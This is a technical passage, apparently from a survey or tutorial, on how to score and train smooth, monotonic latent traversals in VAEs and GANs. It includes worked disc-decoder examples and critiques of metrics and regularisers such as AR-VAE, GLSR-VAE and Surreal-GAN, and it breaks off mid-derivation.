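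The even decoder's score is undefined, and a small error can make it very low. Suppose the second reading is 1.01 instead of 1. The first differences become 1.01, 0.99, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the smoothness is 0.17. An error of a millionth would give the same result, because the formula divides one tiny irregularity by another. So a nearly perfect traversal can score far below a curved one, which seems a serious defect in a measure of smoothness, since training often aims for evenness.

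*DynaHOI* (2026), a benchmark for hands that reach for moving objects, has a score without this problem. It divides the standard deviation of the step lengths by their mean, adds 1, and takes the reciprocal. The even decoder scores 1 (0.99 with the faulty reading), the gentle curve 0.75, and the step decoder 0.31. But rise and fall also scores 1, and by definition so does a traversal in which nothing moves. Latte's smoothness doesn't show the total change in the attribute either, because shrinking every radius to a thousandth of its size leaves the score unchanged. Any of these scores should therefore come with that total change.

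### Spearman's rank correlation

Another way to score monotonicity is to ask how well the order of the attribute values matches the order of the latent values. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank. If no values are equal, and d is the difference between a point's two ranks, the formula for n points is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, like Latte's monotonicity, but the two can disagree even about the direction:

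| Decoder | Radii | Monotonicity | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Rise and fall | 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sawtooth | 4, 5, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| Zigzag | 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6 | 0 | 0.89 |

The even decoder and the gentle curve score 1 on both measures. The step decoder has a rank correlation below 1 because its equal radii are tied in rank.

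With the sawtooth decoder, disc size rises at five of the six steps, but discs on the right are mostly smaller than discs on the left. With the zigzag, disc size falls at every other step but rises overall. Latte's score suits someone who moves the slider in small steps and wants each one to change the size in the expected direction, while Spearman's suits someone who compares settings far apart. Only a Spearman score of exactly 1 or −1 guarantees that the readings are strictly monotonic.

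Spearman's correlation also works without a traversal, on the codes and attributes of many real examples, but it then describes only the encoder.

Both scores average 0 for readings in random order, but not every score does. *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry* (2026) measures smoothness by the average cosine similarity between successive moves, where 1 means the same direction. Random points in a space of many dimensions score about −0.5 on this measure, so a score of 0 is well above chance. The baseline is negative because each pair of successive moves shares a point, which ends one move and begins the next, so their covariance is −σ² while each move has variance 2σ².

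### Re-scoring after a latent shift

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, needed to test many attributes of GAN images at once, such as "indoor lighting" and "wood". For each attribute they:

1. generated 500,000 pictures and scored them with an existing image classifier;
2. took the latent vectors of the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring pictures;
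3. fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, and took the direction n at right angles to it;
4. moved 1,000 new latent vectors a distance of 2 along n, and scored the pictures again.

The last step is necessary because the third one always yields a direction, even for an attribute that the generator barely varies. The re-scoring formula averages the gains and counts every loss as zero:

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\Big(F\big(G(z_k + 2n)\big) - F\big(G(z_k)\big),\; 0\Big)$$

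G is the generator, F is the classifier's score and K is the number of samples. To see what the formula rewards, use the radius as F and start each disc decoder from −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1:

| Decoder | Re-scoring | Same, with losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gentle curve | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Step | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rise and fall | 1.6 | 0 |

The step decoder scores highest, and the rise-and-fall decoder scores nearly as high even though its gains and losses cancel out. Even a direction that raised and lowered an attribute at random would get a positive score. Re-scoring can therefore show that a direction can raise an attribute, but not that it does so gradually or from every starting point.

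The method worked well for Yang and colleagues' purpose. It ranked "sunny" highly for generators of outdoor scenes and "lighting" highly for generators of indoor ones. They also applied it to separate layers of StyleGAN and asked 20 people which layers were best for changing each kind of property. The layers the method had picked received 95% of the choices for room layout, 90% for objects, 85% for attributes such as lighting and 75% for colour scheme.

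### Data without known factors

All of these scores require someone to name an attribute first. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, start instead from every feature in the output, such as each measurement in a table of wines. Their model, bfVAE, combines the β-VAE with a method from Kim and Mnih, and minimises

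$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\big|D_{KL} - C\big| + \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\textstyle\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The target C lets the code carry a set amount of information without a penalty, and the last term penalises dependence between latent dimensions.

After training, Lang and colleagues move one latent dimension at a time through 500 or 1,000 points and calculate the variance of each output feature along the way. They average the variances over many examples to make a table of which dimension affects which feature. A property may end up in the first dimension in one training run and the third in another, so they repeat the training, usually ten times, and match dimensions with similar effects before averaging. For white wine, one dimension mostly changed density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide, which a wine expert could recognise as related to flavour.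 Two of the six dimensions had almost no effect.

Variance doesn't depend on order, so the radii 0 to 6 have a variance of 4.67 whether they appear in sequence or scrambled. The variance is 4.81 for the gentle curve, 4.95 for the rise and fall, and 10.29 for the step decoder. So the procedure can find the dimension that controls the radius, but someone still has to check whether the radius changes smoothly or monotonically along that dimension.

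Lang and colleagues condense the table into an index from 0 to 1, which is high if the dimensions affect different features, cover most of the features and contribute evenly. Their model scored 0.89 and 0.91 on two artificial data sets but only 0.12 on photographs of celebrities. They report that the index consistently agrees with the disentanglement scores of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih, which require known factors. This holds for the larger artificial data set, but on the smaller one, the β-VAE came last of six models on the version of the index that uses the known number of factors and third on Kim and Mnih's score. Over the six models, this version's rank correlation is only 0.46 with Kim and Mnih's score, compared with 0.89 with the score of Higgins and colleagues. The index seems useful for choosing between models, but less so as a replacement for known factors.

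### Range, step size, threshold and averaging

The same decoder can pass or fail depending on how someone sets up the test:

| Choice | Decoder | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Rise and fall | −3 to 3: monotonicity 0 | −3 to 0: monotonicity 1 |
| Step size | Rippled line, r = 3 + z + ½ sin(2πz) | Step 1: monotonicity 1 | Step 0.25: monotonicity 0 |
| Step size | Steep formula that imitates the step decoder | Step 1: smoothness 0 | Step 0.001: smoothness 0.97 |
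| Threshold | Step decoder with reading errors of 0.01 | ε = 0.001: monotonicity 0 | ε = 0.02: monotonicity 1 |
| Undefined scores | Direction that works from 10 of 100 starting points and does nothing from the rest | Left out: monotonicity 1 | Counted as 0: monotonicity 0.1 |

A traversal's range should cover the region where codes occur. Lang and colleagues found that a fixed range for all examples can miss this region, and got better results by centring the range on each example's own code. Longer paths also tend to be less smooth. *Smooth Like Butter* (2024) used VAEs to blend one lattice structure into another, and smoothness fell as the latent distance between the two ends grew. Two models may therefore differ in smoothness just because one was tested over a longer path.

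With a step of 1, every reading of the rippled line falls where the ripple is zero, so the traversal looks perfectly even. Finer steps reveal the line's reversals, but they make the steep formula look smoother, since steps of 0.001 show its jump as a short, smooth climb. Halving the step is a sensible way to check whether the conclusion depends on step size.

Finer steps also magnify reading errors, because the first difference divides by δ. An error of 0.01 changes the slope by 0.01 when the step is 1, and by 0.1 when the step is 0.1. Latte sets the threshold to 0.001 by default, whatever the attribute's unit (pixels or years of age, for example). The threshold should instead be based on the size of the reading errors. If it is too high, it will hide real reversals.

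The package also leaves undefined monotonicity scores out of the average by default, so a direction that does nothing from 90% of starting points can still score a perfect 1. Users can count these cases as 0 instead. An average can mislead even when every score is defined. If 80 traversals score 1 and 20 score −1, the average is 0.6, the same as for 100 traversals that each have eight rises and two falls. The first direction is reliable for most pictures but backwards for some, while the second is unreliable for all of them. Latte can return the individual scores, which let users distinguish these cases.

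Averaging the attribute before scoring is worse. In the earlier example of two starting points with opposite responses, the monotonicity scores are 1 and −1, but averaging the radius first gives a score of 1.

### Errors from the measuring instrument

A short program can measure the radius of a disc, but researchers usually rely on a classifier to measure smiles or indoor lighting. The classifier's errors then look like decoder errors in the score.

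The commonest fault is probably saturation. Suppose that the even decoder draws the discs, and a classifier reports the probability that a disc is large:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(r-3)}}$$

| Radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.99999 |

The readings have a monotonicity of 1 but a smoothness of only 0.07. The discs grow evenly, so the abrupt change comes entirely from the classifier. Taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the readings into 4(r − 3), a straight line. This works exactly here because the classifier has a logistic form. With a real classifier, it should reduce the problem but won't always remove it. Saturation also affects re-scoring, since a picture's probability can barely rise if it is already 0.98.

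A classifier's reading can also jump to a wrong value on pictures unlike its training data. If the training data had no disc with a radius above 5 and the classifier reads a radius of 6 as 3, the even decoder's readings become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3. Because of this one wrong reading, monotonicity drops to 0.67 and smoothness is 0. The error is at the end of the range, where generated pictures are most likely to look unusual.

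Some attributes, such as eyeglasses, have no intermediate values to measure, so a jump in the measured value may accurately reflect the generated images. *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs* (2022) scores how close to linear the change in an attribute is, but only for properties that can vary continuously, such as age or smile. For eyeglasses and earrings, it recommends measuring image diversity instead.

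Testing the instrument on examples with known values can separate its errors from the decoder's. For the disc classifier, this means drawing discs of radius 0 to 6 without the decoder and scoring its readings as if they came from a traversal. *Sensitivity Analysis of Generative Spatial Audio Metrics* (2026) applies the same idea to metrics for generated surround sound. It moves a sound along a known path around the listener and checks whether each metric changes without sudden breaks and gives similar readings at matching angles on the left and right. If a metric jumps during such a test, a jump at the same place in a traversal is not evidence of a fault in the decoder.

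## Training a latent space to be smooth and monotonic

A designer can train a latent dimension to follow a chosen attribute, instead of searching for such a dimension after training. The usual method adds a term to the training objective that penalises codes or outputs in the wrong order.

### Fixing the slope

Hadjeres and colleagues introduced an early form of this method, geodesic latent space regularization (GLSR-VAE), for their Bach-style melodies. If g(x) is the number of notes in a melody x, the decoder's average note count at z is

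$$G(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x|z)}[g(x)]$$

Training rewards the model when the slope of G along the first latent dimension is close to a target:

$$R(z) = \log r\!\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_1}\right)$$

The designer chooses r, a probability distribution over slopes. Hadjeres and colleagues used a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.1, so R equals −5(slope − 2)² plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the penalty is 0 for a slope of two notes per latent unit, 20 for a slope of 0, and 80 for a slope of −2. Any departure from a slope of 2 is penalized, so this trains for a constant rate of change as well as monotonicity.

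The target slope has to fit the prior. At two notes per unit, the range from −3 to 3 spans 12 notes. At five notes per unit, it would have to span 30, in a melody with only 32 time slots. When the researchers tried this target (with a variance of 1), the slope was too steep, and the latent plane split into two clearly separate regions instead of changing gradually as intended.

With the gentler target, reconstruction accuracy fell by only about 1%. The main restriction is that training needs the attribute's derivative. The average note count has a derivative because it depends on the decoder's probabilities, but a patient's age in a medical record has none.

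### Comparing examples in pairs

Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, removed this restriction by training only for order. Their attribute-regularized VAE (AR-VAE) needs a number for each training example, from any source. For a batch of m examples, the loss takes three steps:

1. Subtract the attribute values of every pair: D_a(i, j) = a_i − a_j.
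2. Subtract their codes in the chosen latent dimension: D_z(i, j) = z_i − z_j.
3. Average the absolute difference between the two results, after bringing both into the range from −1 to 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\tanh(\delta D_z(i,j)) - \operatorname{sgn}(D_a(i,j))\big|$$

The sign function, sgn, gives 1 for a positive difference, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie, so the size of the attribute difference doesn't matter. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, does nearly the same for the difference between codes but changes gradually, which lets training adjust the encoder in small steps. The constant δ sets how far apart two codes must be to count as fully ordered.

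Suppose that a batch contains discs A, B and C with radii 1, 3 and 5, and that their codes are −0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. B and C are in the wrong order. With δ = 1:

| Pair | Sign of radius difference | Code difference | tanh | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1 | −1.3 | −0.86 | 0.14 |
| A, C | −1 | −0.8 | −0.66 | 0.34 |
| B, C | −1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.46 |

The sum covers nine comparisons, because it counts each pair in both directions and also compares each disc with itself, where the error is zero. The loss is therefore 2 × (0.14 + 0.34 + 1.46)/9 = 0.43, and about three quarters of it comes from the pair B and C. Swapping their codes lowers the loss to 0.22.

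The remaining loss of 0.22 comes from the codes being close together. Multiplying all three by 3 would lower it to 0.02, so training can reduce the loss by spreading codes out even when their order is already right. A larger δ reduces this effect. With δ = 10, the loss for the correctly ordered codes is almost zero without any stretching. But tanh is then nearly flat at a difference of 0.5, so the correction to the original B–C pair is about 430 times weaker than with δ = 1. Pati and Lerch nevertheless trained their music models with δ = 10, which may work because an untrained encoder's codes start close together.

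The loss for two melodies with the same note count is lowest when their codes are equal, while the codes of melodies with different counts are pushed apart. For a whole-number attribute, the loss therefore groups the codes into clusters.

The full objective adds this loss, multiplied by a weight γ, to the objective of a β-VAE. The method can handle several attributes at once, each with its own dimension and loss. Pati and Lerch tested it on simple shapes, handwritten digits, Bach chorales and about 20,000 folk melodies, with ten training runs per model and data set. The AR-VAE clearly beat an ordinary β-VAE on rank correlation and on how well a single dimension predicted an attribute. In the β-VAE, even when a dimension followed an attribute well, the attribute sometimes fell as the dimension's value increased, so a user had to check the direction of each dimension after training. Most attributes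 rose as intended along the AR-VAE's trained dimensions, except length for digits and rhythmic complexity for folk melodies.

They also checked whether changing one attribute damaged the rest of the picture. They made 60 variations of each of 10,000 digits and used a classifier to identify the digit in each variation. The AR-VAE's variations kept the digit's identity much more often than the β-VAE's. This test is more informative than the rank correlation because the order loss has no term for the digit's identity.

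### Ordered codes, unordered pictures

The AR-VAE loss compares the encoder's codes with attributes of the training examples and doesn't include the decoder. The decoder learns the order only because it has to reconstruct those examples. If other latent dimensions also carry the attribute, the decoder can rely on those, and changing the trained dimension alone may have little effect.

*Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in heart scans. It combined the AR-VAE loss with a classifier that separates healthy hearts from hearts damaged by a heart attack, and trained on 70 people, with 30 held back for testing. The average rank correlation between attributes and codes was 0.97, compared with 0.46 for a β-VAE. The decoded hearts visibly grew along the dimensions for heart volume and muscle volume. Nothing visible changed along the dimensions for age, gender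 and tobacco use, although age and gender scored 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1 for how well a single dimension predicted them. So a doctor couldn't learn from the traversal what an older heart looks like, even though the codes were in order.

A penalty also has little force away from the points where training applies it. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, measured this in networks with 500 inputs, whose output was supposed to rise with 100 of them. The table shows the share of points that violated this requirement:

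| Where training applied the penalty | Violations at random points | Violations on shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 93.98% | 90.01% |
| Random points | 0.02% | 19.90% |
| Training examples | 9.25% | 5.57% |
| Mixtures of both | 0.00% | 0.42% |

These networks were predictors, but the lesson should also apply to decoders. The AR-VAE loss applies only at the codes of training examples, and Pati and Lerch's traversals run from −4 to 4, a range whose outermost codes are rare. Testing whether the order holds at those codes requires decoding them and measuring the outputs.

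### Severity that only accumulates

Brain scans rarely come with a severity score for each kind of damage, so *Surreal-GAN* (Yang, Wen and Davatzikos, 2022) trains its latent space to be ordered by severity using only labels that separate patients from healthy people. Its generator f takes the volumes x of 139 brain regions in a healthy person, together with a severity z between 0 and 1 for each pattern of disease, and produces the volumes of an artificial patient. A discriminator compares these volumes with those of real patients.

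To impose order, training draws a second severity vector z′ that is at least as high as z for every pattern, and penalises any region that has changed less at the higher severity:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\max\big(|f(x,z)-x| - |f(x,z')-x|,\; 0\big)\big\|$$

If a region has shrunk by 5 units at z but only 3 at z′, it adds 2 to the penalty before the norm is taken. If it has shrunk by 8 at z′ instead, it adds nothing. Unlike the AR-VAE loss, this penalty applies directly to the outputs. Another term keeps the artificial patient close to the healthy person when all severities are below 0.05. Limits on the network's weights bound its Lipschitz constant.

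The penalty is based on the assumption that regional changes only grow or stay constant as a disease pattern becomes more severe. A region that first swelled and later shrank would violate this assumption, because its volume would pass through its healthy value as it shrank.

The first test could not check this assumption because the simulated damage always increased with severity. The researchers made artificial patients from 900 healthy people by shrinking selected regions by up to about 30%, in proportion to a random severity. Surreal-GAN ranked the severities with a concordance of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of five other methods reached 0.68.

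The test on 2,204 real patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment is better evidence that the scores are meaningful. The model found one pattern of widespread shrinkage in the cortex and another concentrated in the medial temporal lobe. Although training used no data on memory, genetics or blood pressure, both scores were higher in people with worse memory (correlations of −0.45 and −0.47). Only the medial temporal score was related to a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's, and only the cortical score was related to high blood pressure. But each person was scanned once, so the data can't show whether a person's damage only accumulates.

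Repeated scans of a patient have a real order in time. *Learning the irreversible progression trajectory of Alzheimer's disease* (2024) penalises a model for predicting lower severity at a later visit than at an earlier one. Comparing only neighbouring visits proved too weak, because a last visit with lower predicted severity than all the earlier ones counts as a single error. The method instead compares all pairs of visits, as the AR-VAE loss does with examples, and gives more weight to visits further apart. It imposes irreversibility rather than testing it, so it would count a patient's real improvement as an error.

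### Networks that cannot reverse

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, built monotonicity into the network itself. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has an adjustable curve on each connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight. The curve rises if its coefficients are in increasing order. The researchers ensure this by making each coefficient equal to the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. For instance, the parameters 0, −1 and 0.5 give the coefficients 0, 0.37 and 2.02. The other weights are also exponentials, so no output can fall when an input rises, whatever values training gives the parameters.

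The guarantee also holds between training points, but it is very restrictive for an image decoder. When a white disc slides across a black background, the pixels it leaves behind must darken. No single dimension of this decoder can move the disc this way, because increasing a latent value can only brighten pixels or leave them unchanged.

Krasnov and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their main test of the latent space by generating pictures of a glowing spot from three factors (width, height and brightness), so that no pixel darkens when a factor increases. The monotonic KAN's rank correlation with the true factors was 83.0 out of 100, compared with 49.4 for an ordinary KAN. A different kind of monotonic network reached 80.1, which suggests that the improvement came from the monotonic constraint and not the KAN design. The monotonic KAN's reconstruction error was higher, at 12.1 compared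 with 5.8 for the ordinary KAN.

However, the correlation compares the sum of the three latent values with the sum of the three true factors. Width and height run from 1 to 10 and brightness from 1 to 100. Unless the researchers rescaled the factors first, brightness accounts for about 98% of the variance of the true sum, and a model could score well by tracking brightness alone. A separate disentanglement score, 72.6 against 10.1, is better evidence that the dimensions followed different factors.

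They also prove that an encoder restricted in this way needs at most twice as many dimensions to keep a data set's examples in the same groups, provided the original groups are ball-shaped. The proof writes each coordinate that isn't monotonic as the difference of two that are. The radii of the rise-and-fall decoder show how this works:

$$(0,2,4,6,4,2,0) = (0,2,4,6,6,6,6) - (0,0,0,0,2,4,6)$$

Both sequences on the right are monotonic, but neither is the radius. A person would have to subtract one from the other to get the radius, so making every coordinate monotonic can make a code harder to read.

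### Order against the prior

A VAE trained for order has two loss terms acting on the same latent dimension. The order loss ties the codes to the attribute, while the Kullback-Leibler term pulls them towards the standard normal prior. In *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions*, Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini (2025) tested whether a model can satisfy both. They trained 18 models on four-bar melodies, one for each combination of three losses, three musical attributes and two values of the weight γ.

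The attributes were contour (the average pitch change between successive notes), rhythm complexity and pitch range. The pointwise loss makes each code match its attribute after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The pairwise loss is Pati and Lerch's, with δ = 10. The power-transform loss reshapes the attribute's distribution before matching codes to it point by point. The two weights are 0.001, which equals the final weight of the Kullback-Leibler term, and 1.

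The next table gives the rank correlation between the trained dimension and the attribute of the decoded melody, followed by the overlap between the distribution of codes and the prior. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Weight | Loss | Contour | Rhythm complexity | Pitch range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Pointwise | 0.40 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 0.88 |
| 0.001 | Pairwise | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.86 |
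| 0.001 | Power transform | 0.54 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.90 |
| 1 | Pointwise | >0.99 / 0.44 | >0.99 / 0.79 | >0.99 / 0.78 |
| 1 | Pairwise | >0.99 / 0.60 | >0.99 / 0.67 | >0.99 / 0.79 |
| 1 | Power transform | >0.99 / 0.92 | >0.99 / 0.88 | >0.99 / 0.95 |

With the small weight, the codes stayed near the prior, but the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.66, too low for fine control. With the large weight, order was almost perfect under every loss, but only the power transform kept the codes near the prior, while the two older losses pulled them away. Each combination had only one model, so small differences may be due to chance, but the contrast between losses at the large weight appears for all three attributes.

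The correlations come from 22,000 encoded and decoded test melodies, in which all the latent dimensions vary together. They don't directly show what happens when a user changes one dimension and holds the others fixed.

One source of the conflict is the shape of the attribute's distribution. Contour is roughly exponentially distributed, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this shape. After this step, an exponential attribute has no values below −1, but about 16% of draws from the prior fall there. Sampling the prior to generate melodies would therefore often draw from a hole, a region that the codes never covered.

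The pairwise loss doesn't fix the shape of the codes' distribution, so in principle the codes could keep the attribute's order and still follow the normal prior. Only the Kullback-Leibler term favours that arrangement over others in the same order, and its weight was a thousand times smaller. *Conditional Diffusion as Latent Constraints*, a 2025 paper on controllable music generation, uses the same γ = 1 and δ = 10 for its AR-VAE baseline.

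The power transform removes the disagreement about shape. Pettenò and colleagues use the Box-Cox transform,

$$g(u) = \frac{(u+\lambda_2)^{\lambda_1} - 1}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \text{or } \ln(u+\lambda_2) \text{ if } \lambda_1 = 0$$

and choose the two constants before training so that the result is as close to normal as possible. Take five attribute values with λ₁ and λ₂ both 0:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
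|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target code without the transform | −0.95 | −0.77 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 1.80 |
| Target code with the transform | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The transform keeps the values in the same order but spreads out the crowded low ones and pulls in the long upper tail. It is invertible, so a user can still ask for an attribute value of 8 and look up its code.

With the power transform, the attribute does not change at an even speed along the latent dimension. In the example, each latent step of 0.71 doubles the attribute, so the first step adds 1 and the last adds 8. If equal latent steps changed the attribute by equal amounts, the codes would be as skewed as the attribute. For a skewed attribute, a designer must therefore give up either even speed or a normal distribution of codes. The fixed slope of GLSR-VAE favours even speed, while the power transform favours a normal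 distribution.

Noise is a second source of conflict, and the transform doesn't remove it. If random noise shifts the codes, melodies with similar attributes often swap places, so the order loss favours narrow clouds while the Kullback-Leibler term favours wide ones. Suppose that the pooled codes match the prior exactly, but noise makes up only 2% of their variance. The average penalty is still

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.98 + 0.02 - 1 - \ln 0.02\right) = 1.96$$

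This is the downside of storing the attribute accurately. The overlap score doesn't reflect this downside because it pools all the codes, so many narrow clouds can get the same score as a few wide ones.

### Imposed order and discovered order

When a dimension of an AR-VAE follows radius, it does so mainly because radius was supplied as a label in training. The result shows that the encoder can extract the radius and, if the radius of the output discs also follows that dimension, that the decoder can use it. It doesn't show that the model would have organised discs by radius without that label. Newson and colleagues provide evidence of such unsupervised organisation, since the one-number code in their experiment followed a disc's area even though nobody had supplied area as a label.

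An AR-VAE trains on the same attributes that the scores later measure, and a β-VAE doesn't. If the AR-VAE scores higher, that shows the labels were effective, which is useful to someone building a tool, but it doesn't show that the AR-VAE has discovered more about the data.

A latent dimension found without labels can also appear to follow an attribute by chance, because many dimensions were searched. The β-VAE's rank correlation of 0.46 on heart scans is the highest correlation among 64 latent dimensions for each attribute, averaged over the attributes. If it comes from the 30 test hearts, the highest correlation among 64 dimensions unrelated to an attribute would be expected to be about 0.45. A discovered dimension is good evidence only if it also follows the attribute on new examples, or if a search through random codes rarely finds a correlation as high.

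When a model is trained to be monotonic, properties that the training didn't impose can still show what it learned. The AR-VAE loss doesn't depend on step size, so an even traversal would be a finding about the model, whereas GLSR-VAE is trained to produce one. Monteiro and colleagues were surprised to find that, along the dimension for floor colour in pictures of simple scenes, their monotonic models tended to go through the colours in the order of the colour wheel. Unless the training signal already contained that order, it is better evidence of what the models learned than the monotonicity itself.

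## What an abrupt change shows

Training can remove many jumps from a traversal, but some usually remain, and it is tempting to take each one as proof that the latent space is hard to understand. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The output changes abruptly at some point in a traversal.
2. The latent space is therefore badly organised around that point.
3. People cannot predict or control what a badly organised space produces, so the space is poorly interpretable.

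The first claim can be wrong, since a saturated classifier can produce a jump in the scores that isn't in the images. The third fails for cases like the step decoder, which anyone can predict after seeing it once. The second is the weakest, because a jump can come from a hole, a change in another factor, a gap in the data, or a sharp boundary inside the generator. These causes look alike in a row of measured values, and not all of them are faults of organisation.

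### Holes

When a traversal enters a hole in the latent space, its outputs go from valid to invalid or unpredictable, often within a step or two. *Is Disentanglement Enough?* (Pati and Lerch, 2021) found that a latent space can be full of holes and still get good disentanglement scores.

They used dMelodies, a collection of artificial two-bar melodies that *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) puts at about 1.3 million. Nine factors determine each melody: its key note, octave and scale, the rhythm of each bar, and whether the notes of each of four chords run up or down. A program built the melodies from these factors, so a program can also recover them from any melody a model generates.

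The study compared three ways of tying each factor to one latent dimension during training:

- I-VAE attaches a simple classifier to the dimension, which has to predict the factor's category from it.
- S2-VAE makes the dimension match the factor's value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- AR-VAE uses the pairwise order loss that the same researchers had introduced earlier.

All three beat an unsupervised β-VAE on three standard disentanglement scores and did not differ much from one another. They also reconstructed melodies with over 90% accuracy. When Pati and Lerch plotted the codes of real melodies, the values of each factor were clearly separated along its dimension.

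They then looked at the decoder. For each factor, they took a plane through the latent space, with the trained dimension running horizontally and another dimension vertically. They decoded points across the plane and coloured each by the factor's value in the resulting melody. They left a point blank if its melody had no valid value, for example because the notes fitted none of the three scales in the data.

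These plots differed far more than the scores. Moving along the I-VAE's rhythm dimension changed the rhythm, but the plot contained only five of the 28 possible rhythms, and their order didn't match the order of their codes. The S2-VAE changed the rhythm gradually. In the AR-VAE's plot for scale, moving along the trained dimension didn't change the scale, and many points were blank.

To put a number on the blank regions, Pati and Lerch proposed the latent density ratio. They decode 10,000 points from the latent space, calculate the share with a valid value for each factor, and average over the factors:

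| Model | Latent density ratio |
|---|---|
| I-VAE | 0.448 |
| S2-VAE | 0.544 |
| AR-VAE | 0.244 |

Even in the best model, nearly half of the readings were invalid. The encoders had separated the factors, but the decoders had learned to handle only the codes of real melodies, so the separation did not ensure control over the output.

The AR-VAE's ratio may be low partly because of where its codes lie. Its codes for the scale attribute were not centred on the origin, so points sampled around the origin would partly miss the region that the decoder had learned. This explanation fits Pettenò and colleagues' finding that a strong order loss pulls codes away from the prior.

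The ratio doesn't measure jumps. The step decoder would score a perfect 1, because every disc it draws is valid, and so would a decoder that always produced the same melody. Outputs can also decay into nonsense gradually, so a hole need not have a sharp edge. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021) uses "hole" for the discontinuities themselves, which makes a jump evidence of a hole by definition. If holes and jumps are defined separately, a jump can have other explanations.

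One can check for a hole by decoding more points around the jump to see whether the outputs are valid, then encoding the training data to see whether any codes fall there. A region that decodes to invalid outputs and lies far from every code is a hole. If the region is close to real codes, the decoder is probably not robust to small errors.

### A change in another factor

In an entangled space, a traversal meant to change one factor can also change another. Suppose a decoder draws a shape of size 3 + z₁, where size means the radius of a disc or half the side of a square. The shape is a disc if z₁ + z₂ is below 1 and a square otherwise, with a very quick change between the two.

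With z₂ = 0, a traversal along z₁ reaches the change at z₁ = 1, where the size is 4. The area jumps from 50 to 64, so a program that calculates the radius from the area returns 4.5 instead of 4, even though the size itself grows evenly. With z₂ = 2, the same jump occurs at z₁ = −1.

The obvious check is to measure the other attributes on both sides of the jump. Pati and Lerch did this for whole traversals. They made six variations of a melody along the dimension trained for factor m and counted how often each factor n changed:

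$$A(m,n) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \big[\, a_n(z_i^m) \neq a_n(z) \,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the factor changed and 0 if it didn't. In a model with independent controls, only the diagonal entries, where m = n, are high. The AR-VAE had more unwanted changes, on average over 1,024 melodies, than the other two supervised models, although its disentanglement scores were similar. In all three, the scale was the factor that changed most when a user moved some other control. Applying the same count to the two outputs on either side of a jump would show which factors changed there.

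If another factor did change, a different direction may avoid the jump. In the example above, lowering z₂ by as much as z₁ rises keeps their sum constant, so the size grows and the shape stays a disc. The jump then comes from the chosen direction, but a user who has only the z₁ slider will still see it.

Straight directions can fail in this way in real generators too. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, studied W, the second latent space of StyleGAN2. Several popular methods use one global direction per property, such as age, from every starting point. Choi and colleagues instead calculated separate directions at each starting point, using the Jacobian of the mapping network, which outputs vectors in W. These are the directions in which the network's outputs near that point vary most.

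They then moved faces a distance of up to 12 through W. The global directions gave good images over short distances, but over longer ones the faces became distorted, and the statistical distance between 10,000 altered images and real ones rose sharply. This statistical distance stayed much lower along the local directions. Choi and colleagues also found that the local directions turn from point to point. A fixed direction therefore gradually stops following the property it followed at the start, and it can also leave the region that the mapping network reaches. Their long traversals thus combine entanglement with something like a hole, so checking for only one would miss part of the explanation.

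### Gaps in the data

The third cause can arise even when the model has no fault. Suppose that half the training discs have radii of 1.5 or less and the other half have radii of 4.5 or more. A decoder has one latent dimension, with values sampled from a standard normal distribution, and it generates small and large discs equally often.

If the decoder is continuous, the intermediate value theorem forces it to pass through every radius between 1.5 and 4.5. Let this crossing take up a latent interval of width w. With the two kinds equally common, the interval is centred on zero, and the share p of random draws that land in it is

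$$p = 2\,\Phi(w/2) - 1$$

where Φ(x) is the share of the normal distribution below x. The radius changes by 3 over the interval, so the decoder's Lipschitz constant must be at least 3/w:

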